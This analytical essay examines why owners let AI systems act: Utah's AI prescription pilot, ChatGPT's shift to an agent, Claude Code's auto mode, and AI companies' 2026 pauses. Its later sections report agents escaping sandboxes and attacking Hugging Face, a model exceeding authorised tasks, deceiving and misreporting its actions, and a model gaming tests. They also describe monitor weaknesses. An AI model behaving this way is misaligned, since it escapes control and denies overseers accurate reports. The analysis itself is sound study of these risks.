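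The state published Doctronic's results for the first five months, which TechTarget reported in *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the other 28 per cent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the other 9 per cent. They considered 31 per cent of the referrals overcautious.

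Out of every 100 requests, then, doctors held up six or seven that the AI would have approved. Suppose that rate continues into the last phase and the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month. A doctor reviewing all of them beforehand would question about 90. A random sample of 5 to 10 per cent would include only about five to nine of those, and the prescriptions would already have gone out.

Most of these disagreements may be harmless. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic rated the cases it analysed in the first months as minor-to-moderate risk at most, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state by then. State officials also told the medical board, in slides published by the State of Utah, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, some of the 9 per cent reflects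 ordinary differences between doctors. But the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare pointed out in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has started an independent evaluation.

### Who wanted to move the line

Doctronic asked for the exemption, arguing that renewals take up doctors' time and that patients go without medicine while they wait. This is a serious argument in Utah, where all but five counties have areas short of primary care doctors. The company also has a commercial reason, since it charges only $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a 96-second review uses up the entire fee. Reviewing one renewal in 20 would cut the average cost of review to 20 cents per renewal. That saving gives the owner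 a strong incentive to remove the doctor even though speed is worth little here, and Amdahl's law is not needed to explain it.

State officials wanted to lower costs and to help entrepreneurs whose products did not fit existing rules. Doctors' organisations resisted. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after the state had agreed to it. The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It argued mainly that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so patients were already receiving the usual standard of care. It added that the board's role was advisory. The state was therefore defending the programme partly on the basis of human review, most of which later phases would remove.

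The protest had some effect. The state removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, and Nolla met the board before its pilot began. A doctor chosen by the board will oversee the review of Nolla's prescriptions.

The FDA told Politico that the pilot was outside its jurisdiction, and by July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic has held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri.

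A bill in Congress would go further than a temporary waiver. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced H.R. 238, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, on 7 January 2025. It would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee the same day. The bill still had no cosponsors in April 2026, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 238*, and it was still in committee that summer.

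### How much control the doctor keeps

The rule on prescribing has so far kept a human decision in place, though two state agencies were able to suspend it by contract. In October 2026 a doctor still had to approve each Doctronic renewal, the Hungarian news site Origo reported in *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026). The doctors don't appear to be approving renewals automatically, because they questioned 9 per cent of those the AI recommended. That is better evidence of real control than a signature, but it doesn't show how many bad recommendations they missed.

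Humans already play a smaller role than it appears. "The AI is still doing all the work," said Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, while doctors were reviewing every case. Under the contract, the licensing division also agreed not to discipline doctors who rely on the AI, never deal with the patient and serve only as the "named prescriber" of a renewal. Nolla's prescriptions will likewise carry a clinician's name although no person writes them. In the later phases, a pharmacist could receive a prescription with a doctor's name on it that no doctor had read. The contract requires Doctronic to tell pharmacists that an AI produced the renewal, and it preserves patients' right to sue the company.

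Utah could directly measure how much control its reviewers have. Like the experimenters, it could add some deliberately wrong recommendations to the cases that doctors review before anything reaches a pharmacy, and count how many the doctors stop. The contract requires Doctronic to report how often doctors and the AI agree, but a high rate could mean either that the AI is good or that the doctors have stopped checking.

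## Chatbots, 2022 to 2026: how question-answering systems became agents

Doctors still approve prescriptions partly because the law requires a licensed person to do it. When ChatGPT appeared, no comparable rule required chatbot makers to leave every action to a human. They could choose whether their products only answered questions or also acted, so their choices are better evidence of the owner's temptation than anything in medicine. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began connecting it to other software less than four months after its release.

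### ChatGPT as an oracle

OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) described a conversational model that could only reply. It declined questions about current topics because it had no internet access, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. People read its answers and decided what to do with them, which makes the original ChatGPT the closest thing yet to a widely used oracle.

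One of OpenAI's sample conversations shows how much work ChatGPT left to the user. Someone pastes in faulty code and asks how to fix it. ChatGPT asks for more context and then suggests adding one line. The user has to insert the line, run the program and come back if it still fails.

ChatGPT was an unreliable oracle. OpenAI warned that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers, and its training was part of the reason. People ranked several replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scored replies. OpenAI then adjusted ChatGPT to earn higher scores. The scores reflected how much the raters liked an answer, whether or not it was true, and Gwern notes that raters are easily fooled by text that is fluent but wrong.

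ChatGPT also differed from the dangerous system that Armstrong wanted to confine. It was fairly weak, and OpenAI had not yet connected it to anything. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it an "early demo of what's possible". When OpenAI later let ChatGPT act, it was not reversing a decision to keep a dangerous machine passive.

### From writing text to placing orders

On 23 March 2023, 113 days after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI announced plugins, which let the chatbot call other software. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained that language models could only "emit text", and that following any useful instructions in the text required another process. Karnofsky had similarly distinguished a program that displays its best option from one that executes it, and OpenAI was now adding the means to execute.

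OpenAI said users had been asking for plugins since the launch. It also expected that a model that could look things up would make fewer mistakes and could cite pages for the user to check. Its researchers had found in a working paper that language models with tools would probably have a much greater economic impact than models without them.

OpenAI's first tools for ChatGPT mainly helped it to answer questions. The browser plugin could fetch web pages but not submit forms, and the code interpreter ran programs in a sealed environment with no internet connection. Plugins from other companies, including Instacart, Expedia and OpenTable, could also act for a user who explicitly asked. OpenAI's testers found that, without safeguards, plugins could send fraudulent e-mails and bypass safety restrictions.

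Connecting ChatGPT to a service took little work. A developer described the service and what it could do, and ChatGPT read the description and could then call the service when a request seemed to need it. OpenAI's example, for a to-do list, includes a file of 12 lines. This supports Sotala and Yampolskiy's premise that turning an oracle into an agent is relatively easy, at least when the service already accepts commands from other programs.

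Most software is designed for a person with a mouse, and teaching AI models to control it took more research. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, announced a public beta of "computer use" in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). Its model Claude looked at screenshots, worked out how far to move the cursor, and clicked or typed. Anthropic gave a commercial reason in *Developing a computer use model*, saying that so much modern work happens on computers that a model able to use ordinary software would have a huge range of new applications.

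Claude was not yet good at using a computer. On OSWorld, a test of computer tasks, it completed 14.9 per cent, while the next-best model of its kind completed 7.7 per cent and people completed 70 to 75 per cent. During one recorded demonstration, it stopped working on its coding task and started looking at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

Google and Microsoft also announced agents in late 2024, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025). OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, which typed, clicked and scrolled in its own browser (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). At the launch, Altman defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently" and said they would affect how productive people could be (quoted in Willison, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). By July OpenAI had built Operator into ChatGPT. Users could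 now ask it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025).

| Date | Release | New ability | Limits at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Answers questions in text | No internet access |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Fetches web pages, runs code, calls outside services | Browser cannot submit forms; code cannot reach the internet |
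| October 2024 | Claude computer use | Reads a screen, moves the cursor, types | Slow, and unable to drag or zoom |
| January 2025 | Operator | Carries out tasks on websites | Only for US subscribers paying $200 a month |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Combines research, browsing, code and connected accounts | User has to log in to websites; code has limited network access |
| August 2026 | Claude Code's auto mode as the default | Runs commands without asking the user about each one | An automated check blocks those it judges risky |

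OpenAI turned ChatGPT from an oracle into an agent gradually, so it never had to make that decision all at once. In 2023 it ruled out letting its browser submit forms because transactions carried more risk, but in 2025 it advertised shopping. The code interpreter of 2023 had no network access, while the ChatGPT agent's equivalent had "limited network access", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The company added safeguards as it loosened these limits. But anyone writing a rule that oracles must never act would have had to decide which of these steps counted as acting, and the first step only let ChatGPT look things up.

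The cluster of launches between October 2024 and January 2025 is consistent with rivals pushing one another into delegating, but the companies may also have reached the same technical stage at the same time. The commercial motive is clearer, and critics describe it in almost the same terms as the companies do. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book that warns against building superhuman AI, says the shift makes business sense because users want agents and investors are excited about them. It quotes Altman's January 2025 forecast that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce.

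Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025), however, pointed out that every task in the Operator demonstrations was already easy without an agent. If so, the prospect of profit was enough to make companies race to offer agents before customers had gained much from them.

### Gwern's case that acting improves the answers

These reasons all concern what a customer can get done. Gwern's second argument would apply even to an owner who only wanted good answers. He claims that a system able to act will learn more from the same effort, because it can choose what to look up, compute or test.

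Suppose a laboratory wants to know the temperature at which a new plastic starts to crack, to within a thousandth of the range it is considering. A passive system that receives the results of tests at random temperatures needs about 2,000 of them, because most tests fall far from the cracking point and add nothing. A system that chooses each test can begin in the middle of the range. If the plastic cracks there, the system next tries the middle of the lower half, and it keeps halving the range in this way. After ten tests it has divided the range by 1,024.

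Statisticians call this active learning. To reduce the error to ε in such a problem, a passive learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, while an active learner needs a number proportional to log(1/ε), so the advantage grows as the owner demands more precision. Few real problems are this simple, and Gwern presents the result as one for a toy problem.

He finds similar choices at every level of an AI system. While answering, a model can choose which parts of a document to focus on and how long to keep computing. During training, it can concentrate on the hardest examples. Programs can also design better models by trying many variants, and a system connected to the world can run experiments.

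Passive data may not contain the information a model needs. Gwern imagines a robot arm that has to learn to grip. A record of random arm movements would include hardly any successful grips to learn from, because a grip requires a long and precise sequence of movements. An arm that tries something, sees how close it came and adjusts can gradually learn to grip. Records of skilled people can also lack needed information, because experts avoid the stupidest mistakes. A model trained on their behaviour may never see what such mistakes lead to or how to recover from them.

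His best-known example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, reached positions that weren't in its data from human games, and became superhuman.

Gwern's commercial example is YouTube, whose recommendation system used to predict only which video a person would watch next. YouTube replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow. The lead researcher said in 2019 that this was the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The new system also took account of how each recommendation would affect what the viewer did later, and could, in the researcher's words, "lead the users toward a different state". It still only made suggestions, so an owner can train something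 that looks like an oracle to influence people without giving it any new means of acting.

These examples use the word "action" very broadly. A model that decides which paragraph to read twice has changed nothing outside itself, and AlphaGo could lose millions of games without harming anyone. An owner could accept everything Gwern says about learning and let a system browse, calculate and play against itself, but still forbid it to send an e-mail or spend money. His second argument is therefore strong against an oracle that cannot look anything up, but much weaker against one that can read freely and needs permission to change anything. OpenAI's first browser plugin was close to the second kind.

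Some questions, such as how a drug affects patients, need real experiments. A person could approve each of these tests too. The plastic example would need ten approvals, a small burden if each test takes a day. But when a system runs thousands of quick tests, approving them would take longer than running them, and the owner again has the incentive that Amdahl's law describes.

### An agent can always behave like a tool

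Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to take no action except communicating, so it can do everything a tool can, and it can do better when acting helps.

In symbols, let *T* be the set of strategies open to a tool and *A* the set open to an agent, and let *V* measure how well a strategy performs. Every strategy in *T* is also in *A*, so the best value of *V* in *A* cannot be lower than the best in *T*:

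max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*

This argument compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but a real agent first has to find its best strategy. Gwern therefore also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it operates long enough for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. He concedes that agents can be harder to build and need far more computation to train.

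The proof leaves out the risk of acting, which is what worried the people who proposed oracles. Suppose acting saves an owner $5 on each task, but once in 10,000 tasks it destroys $100,000 worth of records. The losses average $10 per task, twice the savings, so the owner would do better with a tool. An agent that knew these odds would leave the records alone, and the proof would still hold. But an agent that had practised on only 1,000 tasks would probably never have seen such a loss, so it would conclude that acting saves money.

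The assumption of enough data therefore fails for rare disasters, and it fails worse for a disaster that can happen only once, because there are no repeated examples to learn from. If the records belong to someone else and the agent's owner never has to pay for them, the agent looks $5 better on every task.

### Barak's reply

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disputes Gwern's account of where intelligence comes from. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a huge, fixed collection of text, which requires no action. Barak observes that nobody could take trillions of training steps if the model had to act and wait for a reward after each one. He estimates that this passive stage used 99.9 per cent of the computation that went into GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, and that the rest turned the model into a chatbot. He compares the passive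 model to a forklift because it supplies most of the intelligence for any agent built on top of it.

Barak does not defend oracles as a policy. He accepts that people will build useful agents, says he isn't arguing that humans must always stay in the loop, and does not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. He disagrees with Gwern about intelligence, not about the owner's motive for letting an oracle act.

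Barak's ratio may even make conversion look easier. If 99.9 per cent of the computation produces a passive model, the owner of that model has already paid for nearly all the computation an agent needs. If the total were $100 million, the adaptation would account for $100,000. Salaries and failed attempts would add a good deal to that, but a company that had already spent almost $100 million on an oracle would be unlikely to abandon an agent over the extra expense.

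Anthropic's experience with computer use mostly supports Barak. Its researchers trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and were surprised by how quickly it learned to operate others. Anthropic described computer use as mainly a way for a model to apply its existing cognitive skills, rather than a fundamental increase in them. But the first breakthrough took a lot of trial and error, so the small amount of computation understates the effort.

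OpenAI's agents partly support Gwern's position. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model behind Operator combined the vision of an existing model, GPT-4o, with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning. Practice at acting added something that predicting text had not. Barak's ratio describes an early chatbot and may be far off for these agents. The two positions are compatible if a model gets most of its knowledge from text and then learns from practice how to use it, which seems the most likely reading of this history.

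### Scores with and without tools

Researchers can test part of Gwern's claim by giving one model the same exam twice, once without tools and once with a browser and a code interpreter. If acting helps a system answer questions, it should score higher with the tools, but finding out why is difficult.

A model might get 40 of 100 exam questions right without tools and 55 with them. It may have worked out the 15 extra answers from evidence it gathered, but if the exam is public, it may have copied some of them from a page that discusses the questions. If it copied ten, only five of the extra answers reflect better reasoning or research. Examiners can reduce this problem by writing new questions, blocking websites that mention the exam, or checking which pages the model opened.

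A code interpreter without internet access allows a cleaner comparison. OpenAI's 2023 version could not go online, and in its early user studies the company found mathematical problems to be a good use for it. On a newly written problem, a model with this tool can calculate and check its work but cannot look up the answer. Even then, the comparison can exaggerate the value of tools, because a model that learned to rely on them during training may do worse without them than one that never had them.

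Customers usually want the right answer and are happy for the model to look it up, so copying matters less to them than to a scientist who wants to know whether acting makes a system more intelligent. An owner deciding whether to add a browser would therefore count all 15 extra answers, including any the model copied, and the incentive to add it would be larger than the gain in intelligence.

### How users gave up approving each step

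Once developers had built agents, customers had to decide how closely to supervise them. The best data on this are about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but notes that users couldn't give it a large task and walk away.

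Many users stopped approving each step long before Anthropic changed the default. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent, according to Anthropic research described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Growing trust may explain only part of this difference, since people who dislike supervising an agent closely may also be the ones who go on to use it hundreds of times.

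Experienced users still paid attention, interrupting Claude Code in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic thinks this is because beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. In the terms that Sotala and Yampolskiy took from the US military, experienced users had voluntarily moved from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

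A rough calculation suggests why. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a separate study of some 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction from a user led to about ten actions on average. If the user spent ten seconds approving each action, a 45-second turn would take 145 seconds. Dropping approval would make the turn about 3.2 times as fast and let the user do something else meanwhile.

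By the summer of 2026, many users who still approved their agents' actions did so as a formality. Users accepted 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

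An approval rate of 97 per cent could just mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a test that Utah could also use on its reviewing doctors. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study, and once in each session it replaced a permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, so they did worse than the radiologists who followed planted errors. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

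The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so programmers working on their own files might be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because customers who do not have to approve each step can run its agent for longer. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

Anthropic used these results to justify removing routine approval. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans start in auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In the experiment, this system blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

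Financial regulators reached a similar arrangement, in which one machine acts and another checks each action before it takes effect. Much as a trading system is shut down after repeated executions, Anthropic's Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. But the law requires brokers to run their checks, while Anthropic's customers can turn theirs off. A trading control also only compares an order with a fixed number, whereas Anthropic's checker has to judge whether a command is dangerous, and in the experiment it misjudged one dangerous command in nine.

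The company reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Keener or busier teams may have adopted it first, so the figure doesn't measure auto mode's effect. But it suggests how much output a customer might think it was losing by continuing to require approval. Revenue is a poorer guide to the value of autonomy, because a ChatGPT subscriber pays one price for answers and actions together.

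### Decisions that people kept

In early 2026, people still rarely delegated work to agents outside programming. The Decoder reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface for developers. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each accounted for a few per cent at most. If all owners were equally tempted to let AI act, the use of agents should have spread more evenly across fields.

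Software suits agents unusually well. The work is already digital, so an agent needs no one to do physical work for it. Programmers know how to set an agent up, and they can often test a result within seconds and restore the old version if it fails. A firm that lets an agent negotiate with customers can't test or undo the results this way, so keeping a person in charge may be sensible. Low adoption outside software could therefore mean that owners are weighing the danger, or only that the products are not good enough yet. Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", in which models could already handle more autonomy than people give them, which counts against the second explanation. It also says that other industries are only starting to try agents.

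Most work with Claude Code was also less autonomous than its longest runs suggest. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, but the median turn stayed near 45 seconds. Experienced users still approved some actions manually in more than half of their sessions.

People also kept most planning decisions for themselves. Anthropic had a model classify the choices made in its 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. The same users approved 97 per cent of individual commands but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented to them.

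The last comparison suggests that approval fails mainly when an agent asks for it too often and about things that are too minor. A plan is short, comes up rarely and concerns something the user cares about. Requiring users to approve every command would probably make them click more without giving them more control, which is also Anthropic's argument against mandating it. Requiring them to approve plans might preserve a real decision, although a person can approve a good plan and never see the harmful command that carries it out. Anthropic still recommends reviewing each action by hand for major changes to systems that customers depend on.

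### Why weak systems are an imperfect test

This history is a fair test of motive because the developers could technically turn their chatbots into agents, their rivals were doing so, and they expected to make money from it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all chose to build agents without a disaster or a dying owner forcing them to. The ambitious claim that owners in general give in to the temptation therefore looks right for developers. It also looks right for their customers in programming, but looks unproven for customers in other fields.

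OpenAI's decision in 2023 to connect a chatbot to a browser is much weaker evidence of what an owner would do with a superhuman system. Nobody at the company had reason to think that a chatbot with a browser could take over the world, so the decision showed only that OpenAI would accept modest risks for a large market. A company willing to take those risks might still refuse much larger ones.

Anthropic made this argument explicitly in 2024. It judged that Claude did not yet need the stricter safeguards planned for models that could cause catastrophes, and it preferred to introduce computer use then, so that its staff could learn to deal with the problems while the stakes were low, rather than first add it to a much more dangerous model. This policy is reasonable for a company that expects agents to arrive anyway, but it means that customers, products and revenue will already depend on agents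 by the time a dangerous model exists. Keeping that model passive would require withdrawing something people use every day, which is harder than never having offered it.

*If Anyone Builds It* doubts that owners will have even this choice. It argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its makers intend. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks by returning the values that a test expected instead of solving the problem, though Anthropic had not asked for this. However, the model was already working as an agent when it cheated, so the example is evidence that agents pursue goals their owners did not choose, not that a system trained only to answer would become an agent by itself.

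The AI companies' pauses in 2026 provide the first real evidence of how developers behave once they believe a model is dangerous.

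## Voluntary restraint: the AI companies' pauses and pledges of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks, halted more in September, and then decided not to release a new model built to work with less human help. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier work that summer. Unlike the launches of the early chatbots, these decisions show how owners treat systems they have reason to fear.

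### When holding back pays

Suppose two AI companies each have an oracle and must decide whether to let it act. If both hold back, each earns, say, $3 billion. If only one lets its system act, it wins over its rival's customers and earns $4 billion, while the rival earns nothing. If both let their systems act, each earns $2.5 billion, because they split the customers and both spend money on the race. A company that lets its system act must also subtract *c*, the loss it expects from accidents the system causes.

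| Company's choice | Earnings if the rival holds back | Earnings if the rival acts |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Act | 4 − *c* | 2.5 − *c* |

When *c* is below 1, a company earns more by acting, whatever its rival does. If *c* is 0.5, for example, a company that acts earns 3.5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival acts. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies act and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had held back.

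When *c* is between 1 and 2.5, a company's better choice depends on what its rival does. If *c* is 2 and the rival holds back, the company earns 3 by holding back too and 2 by acting. If the rival acts, the company earns nothing by holding back and 0.5 by acting. Once both companies are holding back, neither gains by acting alone, but each has to trust the other to keep holding back.

How much the companies must trust each other depends on the danger. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then earns 3*p* on average and acting earns 2.5 + 1.5*p* − *c*, so holding back is better when *p* is greater than (2.5 − *c*)/1.5. If *c* is 1.2, the probability that the rival holds back must be more than about 87 per cent, but if *c* is 2, it only has to be more than one in three.

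When the level of danger is above 2.5, a company does better by holding back even if it expects its rival to act. Companies that judge their own interests accurately would therefore hold back without a treaty.

That view may be rare, because *c* is the company's own estimate of its own losses. If an accident would cost the public 10 and the company 0.5, the company will act. An accident can also raise the estimate suddenly, even though the danger has not changed. A company can lower *c* by spending on safeguards. Suppose it spends 0.3 and cuts *c* from 2 to 0.5. Acting then costs it 0.8 in total, less than 1, so it will act whatever its rival does. A pause to build safeguards can therefore prepare a company to act.

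### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut them down (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that let them execute code or use internet-connected tools (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each type of job separately.

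OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, though smaller-scale training continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI delayed because of the attack and because it had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability classed as Critical under its safety rules. The company kept the model and strengthened the barriers and monitoring around it. In September it unveiled GPT-6 Astra, which Sam Altman credited with a "new capability level", according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

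OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for the automated systems that now monitor its models during training and testing, which use about 20 per cent as much computation as the work they monitor. If OpenAI had a fixed amount of computation for both, it could do only about 83 per cent as much of that work as before (100/120). The monitoring continues after a pause ends, so it may matter more in the long run than the two lost weeks.

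### The second pause, September 2026

On 20 September an agent was practising an information search in an environment OpenAI had tried to seal off from the live internet. It found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), said this was serious because its safety case (its argument that the training was safe) had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

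The monitoring raised an alert, but the training run failed to stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether they should stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had said that when its system raised a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. If this alert was of that kind, they took about five times as long. People on the loop had also been too slow at Knight Capital, though an AI company should have been expecting trouble two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

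OpenAI also acknowledged that its training had been penalising the behaviour correctly, but the agent had done it anyway. The company abandoned that model's training and decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further.

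Kahn noted that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since announcing improved security on 18 August, and concluded that the improvements were not enough. There may have been another escape. Transluce AI, an independent research firm, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

The halt seems to have affected OpenAI's own research more than its customers. The company later said it had resumed training and "internal inference", which suggests that outside users could keep using its agents during the halt. It also introduced two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same week it announced the halt.

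### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, the day before its annual developers' conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. In tests, the model went beyond the tasks people had authorised without checking with them. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

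NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had improved in another respect, "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. An agent that keeps trying is worth more to a customer, but it may also keep trying past the limits of what it is allowed to do. Jain said there was "a trade-off" for anything to do with safety and alignment, and these two results fit that description.

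OpenAI's decision is the best example of restraint in this history because the company acted on internal tests, not in response to an accident. But the faults also made the model a worse product. A firm that asks an agent to tidy its accounts doesn't want one that also cancels a supplier's contract and leaves this out of its report, so even a purely selfish company might have delayed the launch.

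The company also had other models to sell. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and a spokesperson said more models would follow soon. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI the extra money customers would have paid for an improved version, which was probably much less than the value of its agents as a whole.

### How tool use resumed

OpenAI restarted training and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company counts the pause as 11 days, starting from the incident on 20 September. At first it stopped only the affected run. It announced the wider halt on 25 September, so the wider halt may have lasted as little as six days.

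OpenAI's agents can again use browsers, code environments and software for operating a computer, as long as none of these connects to the live internet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI built them an "offline world" of stored web pages to practise on and lets them communicate only when they have authorisation. The ban applies until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI has not said what improvements would be enough.

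Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for ways out. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and that no route out was easy to exploit without being detected by its monitors. This is a sensible way to test a barrier, but it means OpenAI was relying on capable agents to decide whether it was safe to resume training such agents.

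The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had described a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

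OpenAI has since tried to make its emergency measures routine. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches the public. An internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but OpenAI can still change the procedure.

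### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic once made a stricter promise than any of these. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous models, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

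The old pledge committed Anthropic to hold back whatever its rivals did, which in the two-company game means earning 0 if the rival acts. The new policy lets Anthropic take its rivals into account, which is the best reply when the danger, *c*, is between 1 and 2.5. A company with a lead also loses less by holding back. If it were so far ahead that it would still earn 2 while holding back against an active rival, it would do better to hold back whenever *c* is above 1, without having to trust anyone.

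The change also has a public-spirited justification. If a careless rival will build the dangerous system anyway, a careful company that stops may lose its influence over the technology without making anyone safer. But every company can reason this way about the others, and then none of them stops. The reasoning also fails when the danger is greatest. When *c* is above 2.5, a company should hold back even if it is behind, so a developer that checks its competitors' progress first could make its worst mistake.

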